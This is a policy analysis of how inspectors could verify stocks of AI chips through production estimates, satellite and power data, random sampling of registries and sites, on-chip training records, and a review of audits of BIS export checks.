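Errors in the estimated total are as large as the one million chips that might be hidden. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that a mistake over Oracle's chips had inflated both the "other" category and the total by around a million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates Google's own chips at almost four million, with a confidence interval from 3.1 to 4.5 million. If the total of 20.2 million is wrong by 5% either way, an estimated hidden stock of one million could really be anything from zero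 to two million. The dataset also covers only five chip suppliers, so chips from other suppliers are missing from both the total and the list of owners.

The hidden part can also be estimated from the cases that have come to light. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) added up allegations of smuggling to China, which totaled nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then assumed that the authorities and journalists detect between 10% and 80% of smuggling, most likely about 25%, a figure influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. After a discount for false allegations and shipments that never arrived, this gave about 530,000. A separate estimate from the number of Chinese dealers and their sales gave about 700,000. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 660,000 and a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

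The two estimates roughly agree, but both have wide ranges and draw on some of the same cases. Adding the 660,000 to the unexplained million would be a mistake, because smugglers bought most of these chips from legitimate sellers and the production total already includes them.

Auditors can also compare two records of the same trade. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. Investigators can find a mismatch like this without visiting any site and use it to decide where to look, though it can have innocent causes.

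None of these methods is precise enough for a threshold like the one CNAS proposed. Ten thousand chips are about 0.05% of the 20.2 million, so a production total would have to be accurate to within that margin. Estimates from revenue will never be that accurate. Manufacturers' own records might be, because they can list every chip by serial number.

Checking those records looks feasible because so few companies make the essential parts. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory, and that only three firms make that memory. An auditor could compare the number of finished chips with the parts shipped to make them, so several companies would have to falsify their records consistently to hide a false total. China's own production is harder to check this way. Huawei recently overtook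 Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, so an audit would need access in China too.

If inspectors could track every new chip, the unknown part of the stock would stop growing, and they would need to search only for chips made before tracking began. That older stock grows until tracking starts. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that new computing capacity is doubling every nine months, so a treaty that starts tracking a few years from now would begin with a much larger total and probably a larger error.

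### Finding a hidden data center

Chips are useful for training large models only when they are installed, powered and cooled, which makes them easier to find. Koopmanschap and Barten assessed how well the available methods for detecting facilities work at different facility sizes, assuming that each H100-equivalent needs about one kilowatt.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer would see | Can searchers find it? | And if the owner hides it? |
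|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large cooling plant | Yes | Probably, but not certainly |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly | Not reliably |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | With difficulty | Unlikely |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | Rarely | Very unlikely |

The 10 MW threshold comes largely from one program, written by Joshua Clymer, that searches satellite images for data centers. It found every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. Four is a small number, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. The threshold is also based on power rather than computing, so if newer chips do twice as much work per watt, a 10 MW building can hold 20,000 H100-equivalents.

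The program works because a large data center has more cooling equipment than its size would suggest. A facility with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a tower on such a small building is unusual. But 3% of a million buildings is 30,000, so analysts would still have to separate the tall arrays that a data center needs from ordinary rooftop units, and then look for other evidence.

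Electricity records can help inspectors find undeclared data centers, because a data center draws nearly the same power day and night, while most offices don't. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some using up to 500 MW. A government that wants to hide a data center can also generate the electricity on site or order the utility to withhold its records. Inspectors can get satellite images without that government's cooperation, but the images don't show what is underground.

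An owner might instead put a data center on the seabed. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser considered a training run there on 100,000 H100-equivalents in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026). Power and cooling would be manageable, and the heat would probably be invisible from above except in shallow, calm water. The main obstacle would be repairs, since no technician would be there even to reseat a cable. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour.

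Building an undersea data center would also be conspicuous. It would need a pressure hull like those of full-sized submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries can build, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the necessary power cables. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheat would more likely build underground or disguise a data center as a factory. Sites on land are also easier to find during construction, when the trucks, transformers and workers are hardest to hide.

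Workers can also reveal a secret site. Suppose each person who knows about it has a 2% chance per year of reporting it, independently of the others. With 50 people, the chance of at least one report in a year is about 64%, but with five it is about 10%. The real figures are unknown, and the chances are not independent, because a government can choose loyal staff and threaten the rest. Still, the example shows why smaller sites, which are already harder to find by satellite, are also harder to find through informants.

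These limits are a problem for the stricter treaty proposals. One of the eight plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would require monitoring any cluster larger than 16 H100s, the number in two ordinary servers. The smallest facility that satellites can reliably detect is about 600 times larger. As developers learn to train capable models with less computing power, other plans may need lower thresholds too.

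### Random visits to suspect places

Once analysts have a list of suspect places, inspectors can use it as a sampling frame and apply the usual arithmetic to the places on it.

Suppose an owner has hidden 100,000 H100-equivalents, and inspectors can visit 130 places and always recognize a secret cluster when they visit one. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The table uses the upper figures and adds a case in which small clusters sit in ordinary commercial buildings.

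| How the owner hides the chips | Places on the list | Chance of finding at least one cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 10 clusters of 10,000 in large data centers | 1,325 | 65% |
| 1,000 clusters of 100 in data centers of all sizes | 30,000 | 99% |
| 1,000 clusters of 100 in ordinary buildings | 3,000,000 | 4% |

Splitting the chips into many small clusters makes a random visit more likely to find one, if the clusters are in buildings on the list of data centers. Splitting protects the owner only if each cluster can pass for an ordinary business, as one with 100 H100s can. Training one model across 1,000 separate buildings is also slow and difficult, though researchers are working on methods that need less communication between sites.

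Intelligence improves the odds of finding a hidden site by shortening the list of places to inspect. If an owner has one hidden site among 1,325 large data centers, 25 random visits have a 2% chance of finding it. If analysts can narrow the list to 50 suspects, with an 80% chance that the hidden site is among them, 25 random visits have a 40% chance. Visiting all 50 raises the chance to 80%, and revisiting them cannot raise it further.

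Choosing buildings at random from an agreed list might also make governments more willing to use their inspection rights. In a challenge inspection, someone has to make an accusation and loses face if the building is empty. If a public draw picks the building, nobody has to accuse its owner or explain where the suspicion came from. Including plenty of harmless buildings would help protect the sources behind the list, but some of the visits would be wasted.

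## A sampling plan for AI chips

Nobody has a complete list of the places where smuggled chips might be, but a government that licenses chip exports can list the chips it has allowed out. In a CNAS working paper from October 2023, Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed that BIS keep such a list and sample from it to find out whether foreign buyers still had their chips or had passed large numbers of them on to China.

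### The CNAS proposal

The plan would work like this:

1. BIS sets up a registry of exported chips. Owners report when they resell, destroy or lose one.
2. Every two weeks, BIS draws identifiers at random from the registry and tells the owners to present those chips at short notice.
3. The owner mails each chip to a regional office of the US Commercial Service, part of the Commerce Department. BIS could send inspectors instead, which CNAS calls the "gold standard," but mail is cheaper.
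4. Staff at the office scan the chip's identifier, look for signs of tampering and check from the package receipt that it came from the expected place.
5. They send the chip back within a day or two.
6. If a chip fails the inspection or doesn't arrive in time, BIS can investigate its present and past owners, visit the owner's site, or temporarily bar the owner from buying more.

CNAS assumed a stock of one million exported chips and a violation threshold of 10,000. By the usual formula for large stocks, a 90% chance of detection requires

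ln(1 − 0.9) / ln(1 − 10,000/1,000,000) = 229 checks

To have that chance within any six months, BIS would need to make about 460 checks a year, or about 18 every two weeks. CNAS rounds this to checking one chip in 2,000 each year.

The 90% chance of detection applies to chips that are already missing when the six months begin. If a smuggler removes 10,000 chips at a steady rate over the six months, only half of them are missing on average, and the chance is about 68% by the end of that period. It reaches 90% three months later.

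The checks could also find nothing missing despite substantial smuggling. CNAS wrote that ideally only tens or hundreds of chips would reach China each year, but if 500 of the million were missing, 229 checks would have only an 11% chance of finding a gap. The plan could detect smuggling on the scale of a large training cluster, but it couldn't show that smuggling had fallen to the level CNAS wanted.

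The table gives CNAS's estimate of the yearly cost.

| Item | Cost a year |
|---|---|
| 33 staff, at $300,000 each including overheads | $9.9 million |
| Scanners and cameras | $0.12 million |
| 100 replacement chips to lend to owners | $0.8 million |
| 500 inspections, at $200 each | $0.1 million |
| Total | $10.92 million |

Inspections make up only 1% of the total cost. CNAS budgeted for 30 offices that could each check 1,000 chips a year, so at first most of the staff would have little to do. Adding inspections would be cheap. The total cost would rise to $11.8 million for 5,000 inspections and, at the same prices, to about $16.8 million for 30,000, the most the offices could handle. CNAS thought BIS could run a pilot for less than $1 million by building the registry and using some of the visits it already makes.

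### A much larger stock

The figure of one million chips is out of date. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, a New York Times article by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, gives a world stock of about 20 million and a forecast of about 200 million by the end of 2028. Both figures come from Epoch AI, which counts in H100-equivalents and includes chips designed by Google, Amazon and China's Huawei. The stock of exported American chips is therefore smaller, but 20 million is a convenient number for redoing the calculation.

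| Stock | Violation threshold | Checks every six months | Checks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 229 | about 460 |
| 20 million | 10,000 | about 4,600 | about 9,200 |
| 20 million | 100,000 | about 460 | about 920 |
| 200 million | 10,000 | about 46,000 | about 92,000 |
| 200 million | 100,000 | about 4,600 | about 9,200 |

At CNAS's prices, 9,200 checks a year would cost about $12.7 million in total, only slightly more than the original program. The larger stock becomes a problem only at 200 million chips, where a threshold of 10,000 would require three times as many checks as the 30 offices could make.

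Raising the threshold to 100,000 chips would cut the work by nine-tenths. This makes sense if the aim is to stop a rival from matching the leading developers, because the largest training clusters have grown and a smuggler needs more chips to keep up. But 100,000 is too high if the aim is to prevent anyone from building a model as dangerous as those of 2023, because a cluster of 10,000 chips can still do everything it could do then, and more with newer chips.

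### When a whole order disappears

The formula assumes that each of the 229 checks is a separate random draw from the whole stock. The CNAS plan meets this condition as long as BIS draws chips one by one and their owners mail them in. If inspectors travel instead, they will want to check many chips at each site, which can make the formula badly overstate the chance of detection.

This is because smugglers often take whole orders. According to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), one smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s. Another facilitated a $103 million order, and Singapore authorities arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million. At the first order's price of $50,000 per chip, the servers in the Singapore case would have held about 7,800 chips. Two orders of that size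 would exceed the threshold of 10,000.

Suppose 1% of the stock is missing and inspectors can make 240 checks. They can draw 240 chips from the whole registry, or visit 20 sites and check 12 chips at each. For the site visits, they choose sites in proportion to the number of chips declared there, so a site with 20,000 chips is twice as likely to be chosen as one with 10,000. This is the same as drawing a chip at random and visiting the site where it should be.

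| How the missing 1% is spread | 240 chips drawn one by one | 20 visits with 12 chips each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the chips are missing at every site | 91% | 91% |
| A tenth are missing at sites with 10% of the stock | 91% | 77% |
| Half are missing at sites with 2% of the stock | 91% | 33% |
| All are missing at a fake site with 1% of the stock | 91% | 18% |

In the last row, each visit has a 1% chance of going to the fake site, so the chance that at least one of 20 visits goes there is 1 − 0.99^20, or 18%. Checking 100 chips at each site instead of 12 would not raise this chance, because a single check is enough to expose a site with no chips. Inspectors would need about 230 visits to reach 90%. An agency that reported 90% confidence after 20 visits and 240 chip checks would be wrong about this kind of smuggling, which is the kind it most needs to detect.

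### Fewer checks for well-monitored operators

Inspectors can make fewer visits by dividing the stock into strata. Suppose 80% of the chips belong to operators whose holdings BIS can verify in other ways. The fake site, which holds 1% of the whole stock, then holds 5% of the remaining fifth. If inspectors draw only from that fifth, 20 visits give them a 64% chance of finding the site, and 45 give them a 90% chance.

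With 20 million chips, the same division would reduce the draws needed every six months from about 4,600 to 920 for a threshold of 10,000, and from 460 to 91 for a threshold of 100,000. The remaining fifth may well be spread across fewer than 920 sites, in which case inspectors could visit them all.

The 80% share is only an example, and the calculation is only as reliable as the other verification. BIS already requires inventory logs and reports twice a year from data centers vetted under its Validated End User program (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). But the operator writes those logs, so somebody still has to compare them with independent evidence. A company's good reputation isn't enough. In the Super Micro case, American prosecutors charged an executive and another senior employee of a large, well-known company.

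If inspectors never visited the trusted operators, a smuggler would have a good reason to work through one, so inspectors should keep a few draws for that part of the stock. A fake site with 10,000 chips would make up 1.25% of it, and ten draws would have a 12% chance of finding the site. That meets the deterrence condition if the operator expects a penalty of at least seven and a half times what it would gain. A large cloud company that depends on American chips might well expect such a penalty, since it could lose its supply.

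### A two-stage plan

A workable plan can combine CNAS's registry with the order of events in the missile treaties, where inspectors named a site first and chose what to check only after they arrived. For a stock of one million chips, with 200,000 outside the well-monitored stratum, the plan would run as follows:

1. **Fix the registry.** BIS saves a copy at a set hour before each draw. Owners can still report changes, but these count only from the next draw.
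2. **Draw the sites.** BIS draws three or four chips at random every two weeks, which comes to 45 in six months, and inspectors go to the sites where those chips should be. If the same large site comes up twice, they check two separate sets of servers there.
3. **Give notice.** BIS names the site a few hours ahead, leaving too little time to bring in servers from elsewhere. From that moment, no server may enter or leave.
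4. **Draw the servers.** After they arrive, the inspectors pick ten servers at random from the registry's entries for that site. They don't pick from a list that the owner has just printed.
5. **Check identity and function.** They compare serial numbers with the registry, make sure that the server runs, and ask each of its chips for a signed reply. They also count the other servers to see whether the total is about right.
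6. **Follow up.** If a server is missing or fails a test, the inspectors seal what they have found and ask for an explanation. If the owner can't give a good one, they draw more servers there and visit the owner's other sites.

Inspectors could check as few as one server per site. Because each site is selected by drawing a chip at random, checking one random server at each of the 45 sites would give a 90% chance of detection, however the missing 10,000 chips were spread. Checking ten servers per site would barely improve the odds of catching a fake site, but it would help much more if an owner had sold only some of the servers. It would also let inspectors say more about each site, since ten checks have an 89% chance of finding at least one server missing if a fifth of them are gone.

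Building the registry would take more work than drawing the samples. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS's existing records cover what exporters have shipped over the years, not what is at each site today. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025) describes a proposal that would help by requiring exporters to tell BIS about any change of location or ownership that involved a foreign party and more than 100 controlled items, within a month of beginning the transaction.

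A month to report a sale is long when chips are drawn every two weeks. An honest company could sell 200 chips and receive a request for one of them before its report was due. If 1% of the entries were out of date for reasons like this, 450 checks would find four or five discrepancies on average, even without any smuggling. The limit of 100 items also lets many small sales go unreported. A registry meant for sampling would need faster reports and a lower limit.

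*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a *chain of custody*, a record of who has been responsible for each chip at each stage. This would make follow-up easier, because the last recorded holder would have to account for a missing chip. Companies would then have a reason to check their customers before a sale. The paper argues that random audits of these records would probably be enough, because a data center for training leading models needs so many chips.

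### Mail or visits

Having the owner mail in a chip costs far less than a visit, but it gives the owner more useful information, because the request names the exact chip and the owner then has time to fetch it. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a deadline of 24 to 48 hours.

Suppose a company in Singapore has registered 10,000 chips and secretly runs them all in China. At CNAS's rate of one chip in 2,000, it will receive about five requests a year, each for a single chip. A flight from southern China takes about four hours, and a chip fits in a suitcase. The company can fly the requested chip back and mail it from a local post office, so both the identifier and the receipt will be genuine.

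CNAS recognized that its plan works only if it is impractical to bring a chip out of China in the time allowed. It assumed that anyone who tried would probably be caught or find the logistics too difficult. Avellar and Grunewald would require owners to use an established courier such as FedEx or DHL, but this shows only where the courier collected the package. They rate random return requests as highly effective, meaning that even a well-resourced buyer linked to a state would struggle to evade them. That rating seems too generous. The requests should work much better against a dealer who has sold the chips to dozens of strangers and can't get a particular one back.

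Visits avoid this problem because the company would have to restore a whole data center, not one chip. But inspectors see the layout of the building and perhaps the names of customers, and somebody has to escort them. The owner also has to agree in advance to unannounced access, most likely as a condition of the export license.

Mail-in checks should disrupt the owner's work only slightly, because technicians already replace chips that fail. CNAS estimated that between 13 and 100 of every 2,000 chips fail each year, while its plan would remove only one for inspection. More recent evidence suggests fewer failures. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year, or nine in 2,000. At that rate, inspections would add about 11% to the number of chips technicians already swap. BIS could also lend the owner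 a replacement while it has the chip.

A company that won't admit inspectors could send whole servers to a neutral site after removing the storage drives, which hold most of its secrets. But this gives the company time to fetch the requested server from somewhere else.

### Other checks and private auditors

Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods that BIS could introduce within about a year. The table gives their rating and the main weakness of each method for checking where chips are.

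| Method | Effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trace a random sample of chips through shipping documents | Low | Smugglers can forge documents |
| Watch the site through fixed cameras | Medium | The owner might substitute AI-generated video |
| Direct a member of staff around the site by live video | Medium | The owner can stage the scene |
| Visit the site | High | Visits cost a lot, and dummy servers can fool inspectors |
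| Ask for random chips by mail | High | The owner can relabel a different chip |
| Time the chip's replies to trusted servers | High | Chips can't reply until someone installs them |

These ratings are the authors' judgments, which they say they did not test. The last method works because signals take time to travel. In optical fiber, a signal covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within a millisecond can't be more than about 100 km away. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million for the software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the network of servers. A smuggler might still get around this method by taking over one of those servers or using unusually fast connections.

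This method could check every connected chip continuously, so it would be a good way to verify the well-monitored stratum. Avellar and Grunewald likewise suggest using it as the first check, with video at intervals and visits for risky exports or suspicious results. But those visits would be targeted, so BIS would also need to make some random ones.

Private auditors could carry out the visits. In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald proposes requiring importers of certain goods to hire one. BIS would accredit the auditors, approve their plans and penalize any auditor that didn't follow its plan. Accounting firms or companies that already test and certify products could apply. At each data center, the auditor would compare the number of servers with the number expected, then inspect a few chosen at random.

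Grunewald estimates that 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months, provided that auditors visit larger sites more often. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price. At about $3,000 per inspection, the 90 site draws a year in the two-stage plan would cost about $270,000, and 460 draws from the whole stock would cost about $1.4 million. BIS itself would need six to 14 staff to run the program.

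The 95% is an average over chips, and most chips are in large data centers. If auditors chose sites at random, in proportion to the number of chips at each, 420 visits in six months would have a 98.5% chance of finding a fake site with 10,000 of the million chips. The chance would be 64% for a site with 2,400, like the order CNAS described, and only 4% for one with 100. A smuggler who knew this would set up many small companies. Each site would then be less likely to receive a visit, but 100 fake sites with 100 chips each are together as likely to receive one as a single site with 10,000.

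An auditor whom the importer pays also has a reason to be less thorough. BIS could reduce this problem by making the random draws itself and having its own inspectors repeat some visits. Grunewald's plan has the advantage that the number of inspectors grows with sales, while BIS has to ask Congress for more money.

### Checking what chips have been doing

All these plans check where chips are, but a chip can be where it should be and still be training a model that the rules forbid. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed sampling chips to find out what their owners had used them for. The title refers to Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, and to how many chips inspectors would have to examine to detect the training of a similar model.

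A large model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which change throughout training. Each chip holds some of them in its memory. In Shavit's scheme, the chip's built-in software copies these weights at random moments and saves a hash of each copy. The owner keeps the copies, along with a record of the data and settings used in training.

Inspectors then draw chips at random. They confirm each chip's serial number, read its saved hashes and look for signs of tampering. The owner has to produce a training record that explains each hash. The inspectors can test whether the record is genuine by repeating parts of the training, and they can use the record to tell whether the training broke the rules.

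A defect here is a chip that took part in a forbidden training run. Suppose that k of the C chips in the stock take part in a run that lasts a year, and that r is the chance that a chip has saved at least one copy in the period under review. For a detection probability of p, the number of checks needed in a year is about

ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − rk/C)

This is the usual formula, adjusted for defects that inspectors can't recognize. Shavit assumed one copy every ten days on average and a review every 30 days, which makes r about 95%. Changing the length of a run barely helps a cheater, because a shorter run needs more chips and a longer one gives inspectors more chances to find a chip that took part.

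The next table gives Shavit's results for a 90% chance of detection. The size of a run is the number of calculations it takes.

| Training run | Calculations | H100s needed for a year | Checks a year among 100,000 chips | Checks a year among 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | 10 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| PaLM (2022) | 3 × 10^24 | 82 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Hypothetical larger model | 1 × 10^25 | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
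| Hypothetical much larger model | 1.3 × 10^26 | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

Larger runs are much easier to detect because they use more chips. Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could find runs of 10^25 calculations anywhere among ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. For comparison, the IAEA had about 280 inspectors in 2021. Several owners could each contribute a few chips to a shared run, and to detect it, inspectors would have to treat all the owners' chips as a single stock.

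The scheme can prove a violation only after the run has passed the permitted size, because until then the saved weights look just like those of a legal run. It also can't cover older chips that lack the necessary security features, or chips that inspectors agree to exempt for other scientific work.

On-chip controls are further off than a registry or site visits. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 ways of controlling or monitoring chips and found that those most useful for a treaty, including proof of how an owner trained a model, were the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough.

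### If states inspected each other

BIS's main concern is companies that break American law. Under a treaty, the cheat might be a government, which can give orders to every company on its territory. It could make a trusted cloud company help it cheat, so the well-monitored stratum would lose most of its value. Inspectors would have to sample the whole stock, where a fake site might hold 1% of the chips, rather than a smaller stratum where it would hold 5%. They would again need about 230 draws to have a 90% chance of finding the site. With a yearly quota of 18 visits, like the one in New START, they would have a 17% chance.

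Mail-in checks would be even weaker, since the government would control the airports, the customs service and perhaps the courier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars on evading inspections, and the keys in today's chips might not withstand that effort either. Ansari argues for applying the IAEA's standard for seals: a state may be able to open the device, but inspectors will be able to tell that it has.

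Scher and Thiergart think states could begin without new technology. Each state would declare its data centers and the number of AI chips in them, and inspectors would check a random sample. If the chips could move between visits, inspectors would also install cameras inside the data centers and monitor everything that passed through the gates. Earlier checks would then remain useful, as they do for nuclear material under an IAEA seal. If nothing could leave unseen, inspectors could spread 230 random site draws over several years and still combine the results.

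If a treaty limited how many chips a state could have, inspectors would also need access to racks and rooms that the operator had declared empty or said held only ordinary computers. Electricity use could help them decide where to look. According to Scher and Thiergart's figures, 10,000 H100s draw about 13 MW. If a site that declared 10,000 was drawing 20 MW, it would have enough power for about 5,000 more. Electricity use is a less reliable guide where old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary ones, share a building.

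The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would therefore discourage operators from mixing the two. It would also gather AI chips into monitored data centers, although large data centers could stay in place and remain privately owned. With fewer sites, inspectors might be able to visit all of them. For undeclared chips, the draft relies on intelligence and challenge inspections.

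The number of checks would be large but has a precedent. Baker assumed a world with 2.5 billion AI chips, far more than exist today, and a violation that used 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. To have a 90% chance of detecting it, inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year. By his estimate, the IAEA already examines about 140,000 items a year. But his figures assume separate random draws, so inspectors who saved on travel by checking many chips at each site would need to examine more.

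## What chip inspections have shown so far

BIS checks exported goods in many countries. Its specialists pick shipments that seem risky rather than choosing at random, and its officers visit the buyers. Two government audits published in 2026 show how well this works. They cover all types of goods that BIS controls, without separate figures for AI chips.

### From a suspicious shipment to a rating

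The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), a report by the department's internal watchdog, describes how BIS carries out an end-use check on a foreign buyer:

1. A specialist searches shipping records, license files and intelligence reports for risky shipments, buyers or destinations, and submits the ones worth checking for approval.
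2. The specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An officer then arranges the visit with the American embassy and the host government.
3. The officer goes to the place where the goods should be and collects evidence.
4. The specialist records the result and proposes a rating within five days. A supervisor makes the final decision.
5. After a bad result, the specialist adds the company to an internal watch list, so that BIS looks harder at its future license applications. BIS may also open an investigation or put the company on its public Unverified List.

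A *favorable* rating means the buyer is using the item as the license and the rules require. *Unfavorable* means the officer found signs of a violation, for example that the buyer had passed the item on. *Unverified* means the officer couldn't complete the check, perhaps because the buyer refused to cooperate or nobody could find the business.

The notification in step 2 can give a dishonest buyer time to prepare. The auditors don't say how much notice buyers usually get, and unlike the missile treaties, the process they describe includes no freeze on moving goods between the notice and the inspection.

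In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, BIS had only 11 export control officers abroad to carry out checks, helped by two agents who traveled from the United States. It recorded 2,988 checks over the two years, or about 1,500 a year. If the 11 officers had made them all, each would have averaged more than two a week.

### One check for every 14,600 exports

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026) counted the post-shipment verifications that BIS approved for goods sent to China and Hong Kong over five fiscal years.

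| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Verifications | Exports per verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 10,300 |
| Total | 9,349,553 | 642 | 14,600 |

The export figures appear to include everything American firms shipped there, not only controlled goods. BIS objected to the audit published in May for also comparing checks with total exports. It said that most American exports are outside its jurisdiction and that some, such as farm products, don't need a national-security check. The share of controlled goods that BIS checked must therefore be higher than the share in the table.

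The low share of exports that BIS checked matters less than how BIS chose them. Both audits treat the low share as a weakness, and in May the auditors wrote that checking less than 1% of exports provides no assurance that the checks reduce the threat. This criticism would be mostly wrong if BIS had chosen the exports at random. If 1% of the 9.35 million exports had been bad, a random sample of 642 would have had a 99.8% chance of including at least one bad export. If all 642 had been in order, the rule of three would have put the bad share below about 0.5%, though that still allows almost 44,000 bad exports.

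The auditors also found that 99 of the 642 verifications were still open in BIS's records. Nobody had carried out 23 of them, which concerned goods worth about $1.75 million. Officers had made most of the other 76 visits, but BIS had not closed the files, and 38 of those had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases, the specialists had not put a company with a bad result on the watch list. BIS managers learned of these problems from the auditors, partly because their computer system can't alert them to overdue checks.

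### Between 5.6% and 19.5%

The May audit covered 676 checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 that mainly concerned Russia and Belarus. BIS was already refusing licenses to ship high-risk goods directly to those countries, so its specialists looked for shipments that a buyer elsewhere might forward there. Officers rated 544 of the checks favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified.

The share of bad results depends on what happened in the 94 unverified cases.

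| Treatment of unverified checks | 2022 (174 checks) | 2023 (502 checks) | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume all were in order | 1.1% bad | 7.2% bad | 5.6% bad |
| Leave them out | 1.4% bad | 8.2% bad | 6.5% bad |
| Assume all were violations | 17.8% bad | 20.1% bad | 19.5% bad |

Leaving out the buyers nobody could check assumes that they were as honest as the rest. A buyer who has sold the goods to Russia has good reason not to respond. In one case, a company ignored the request and turned out to have no premises in Hong Kong, where its goods had supposedly gone. Some of the others may have had innocent reasons, so the range reflects the uncertainty better than any single figure in it. The true figure could even be above 19.5%, because an officer who can't recognize a fake will rate it favorable.

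BIS told the auditors that "almost 20 percent" of the checks had been non-favorable, and that this showed the checks were effective. But in most of those cases, the officers had only been unable to establish that the buyer was legitimate, and had not established a violation.

None of these percentages can be applied to exports in general. Suppose BIS has 100,000 shipments to watch, and its specialists pick out 2,000 that look suspicious. Buyers have diverted a fifth of those, or 400. Among the other 98,000, the diverted share might be 0.1% or 2%. The total would then be about 500 or 2,360, but officers who checked 676 of the suspicious shipments would find about 135 diverted either way. Applying their 20% rate to all 100,000 shipments would give 20,000, which is far too high in both cases. The estimate could also be too low if smugglers knew what the specialists looked for and avoided it.

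Analysts can correct for uneven selection if they know how likely each shipment was to be chosen. BIS couldn't supply that information. The auditors interviewed the eight specialists who had selected the checks and found that they used different methods. One looked at shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back up to five years. Most did not say whether they used BIS's main guidelines for choosing targets, and one was not familiar with them. None had carried out a risk assessment or kept records of the analysis behind their choices.

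The records of the visits were also incomplete. The auditors reviewed 157 checks in detail, including all those with bad ratings. BIS's main system was missing shipping records or other evidence for 111 of the 157. Specialists later produced documents for 79, but they couldn't find even the officer's report of the visit for seven.

The Inspector General had already found in a 2020 audit that BIS selected shipments inconsistently, and BIS agreed to write procedures. The guides it produced explained how to enter data but not how to choose shipments.

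BIS was also slow to act on bad results. Seven of the 38 unfavorable checks had not led to an investigation. Of the 94 unverified checks, 15 had not led to a watch-list entry, and only eight had led to a company being put on the Unverified List. This weakens deterrence, because a buyer with something to hide may expect a smaller penalty for avoiding an inspection than for failing one.

### Adding a random share to targeted checks

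BIS has a strong case for targeting suspicious shipments because it enforces the law, and its first job is to catch violators rather than estimate how many there are. If a fifth of suspicious shipments are diverted and only 1% of the rest, 1,000 targeted checks will find about 200 violations, while 1,000 random checks will find about ten or slightly more. BIS has too few officers (11) to give up that advantage.

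BIS could still choose 150 of its roughly 1,500 checks a year at random from a list of all AI chip exports, and leave the other 1,350 to the specialists. If it found that three of the 150 shipments had been diverted, it could estimate that buyers had diverted about 2% of the shipments on the list, with a 95% range from 0.4% to 6%. At the confirmed rate of 5.6%, 150 targeted checks would have found about eight violations, so BIS would find about five fewer by choosing those checks at random.

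Random checks would also show whether the targeting works, since a high rate of violations among targeted shipments proves little without a baseline. If specialists find violations in 20% of the shipments they pick and a random draw finds them in 2%, the specialists are doing ten times better than chance. If the rates are the same, their targeting is no better than random selection.

For this to work, officers would have to resolve nearly every random check. In the May audit, about 14% of checks were unresolved. At that rate, 21 of the 150 random checks would be unresolved, and the estimate would range from 2% to 16%, before allowing for chance. More checks would not narrow that range. BIS could either announce in advance that it will count a refusal as a violation or keep investigating until it knows where the goods are.

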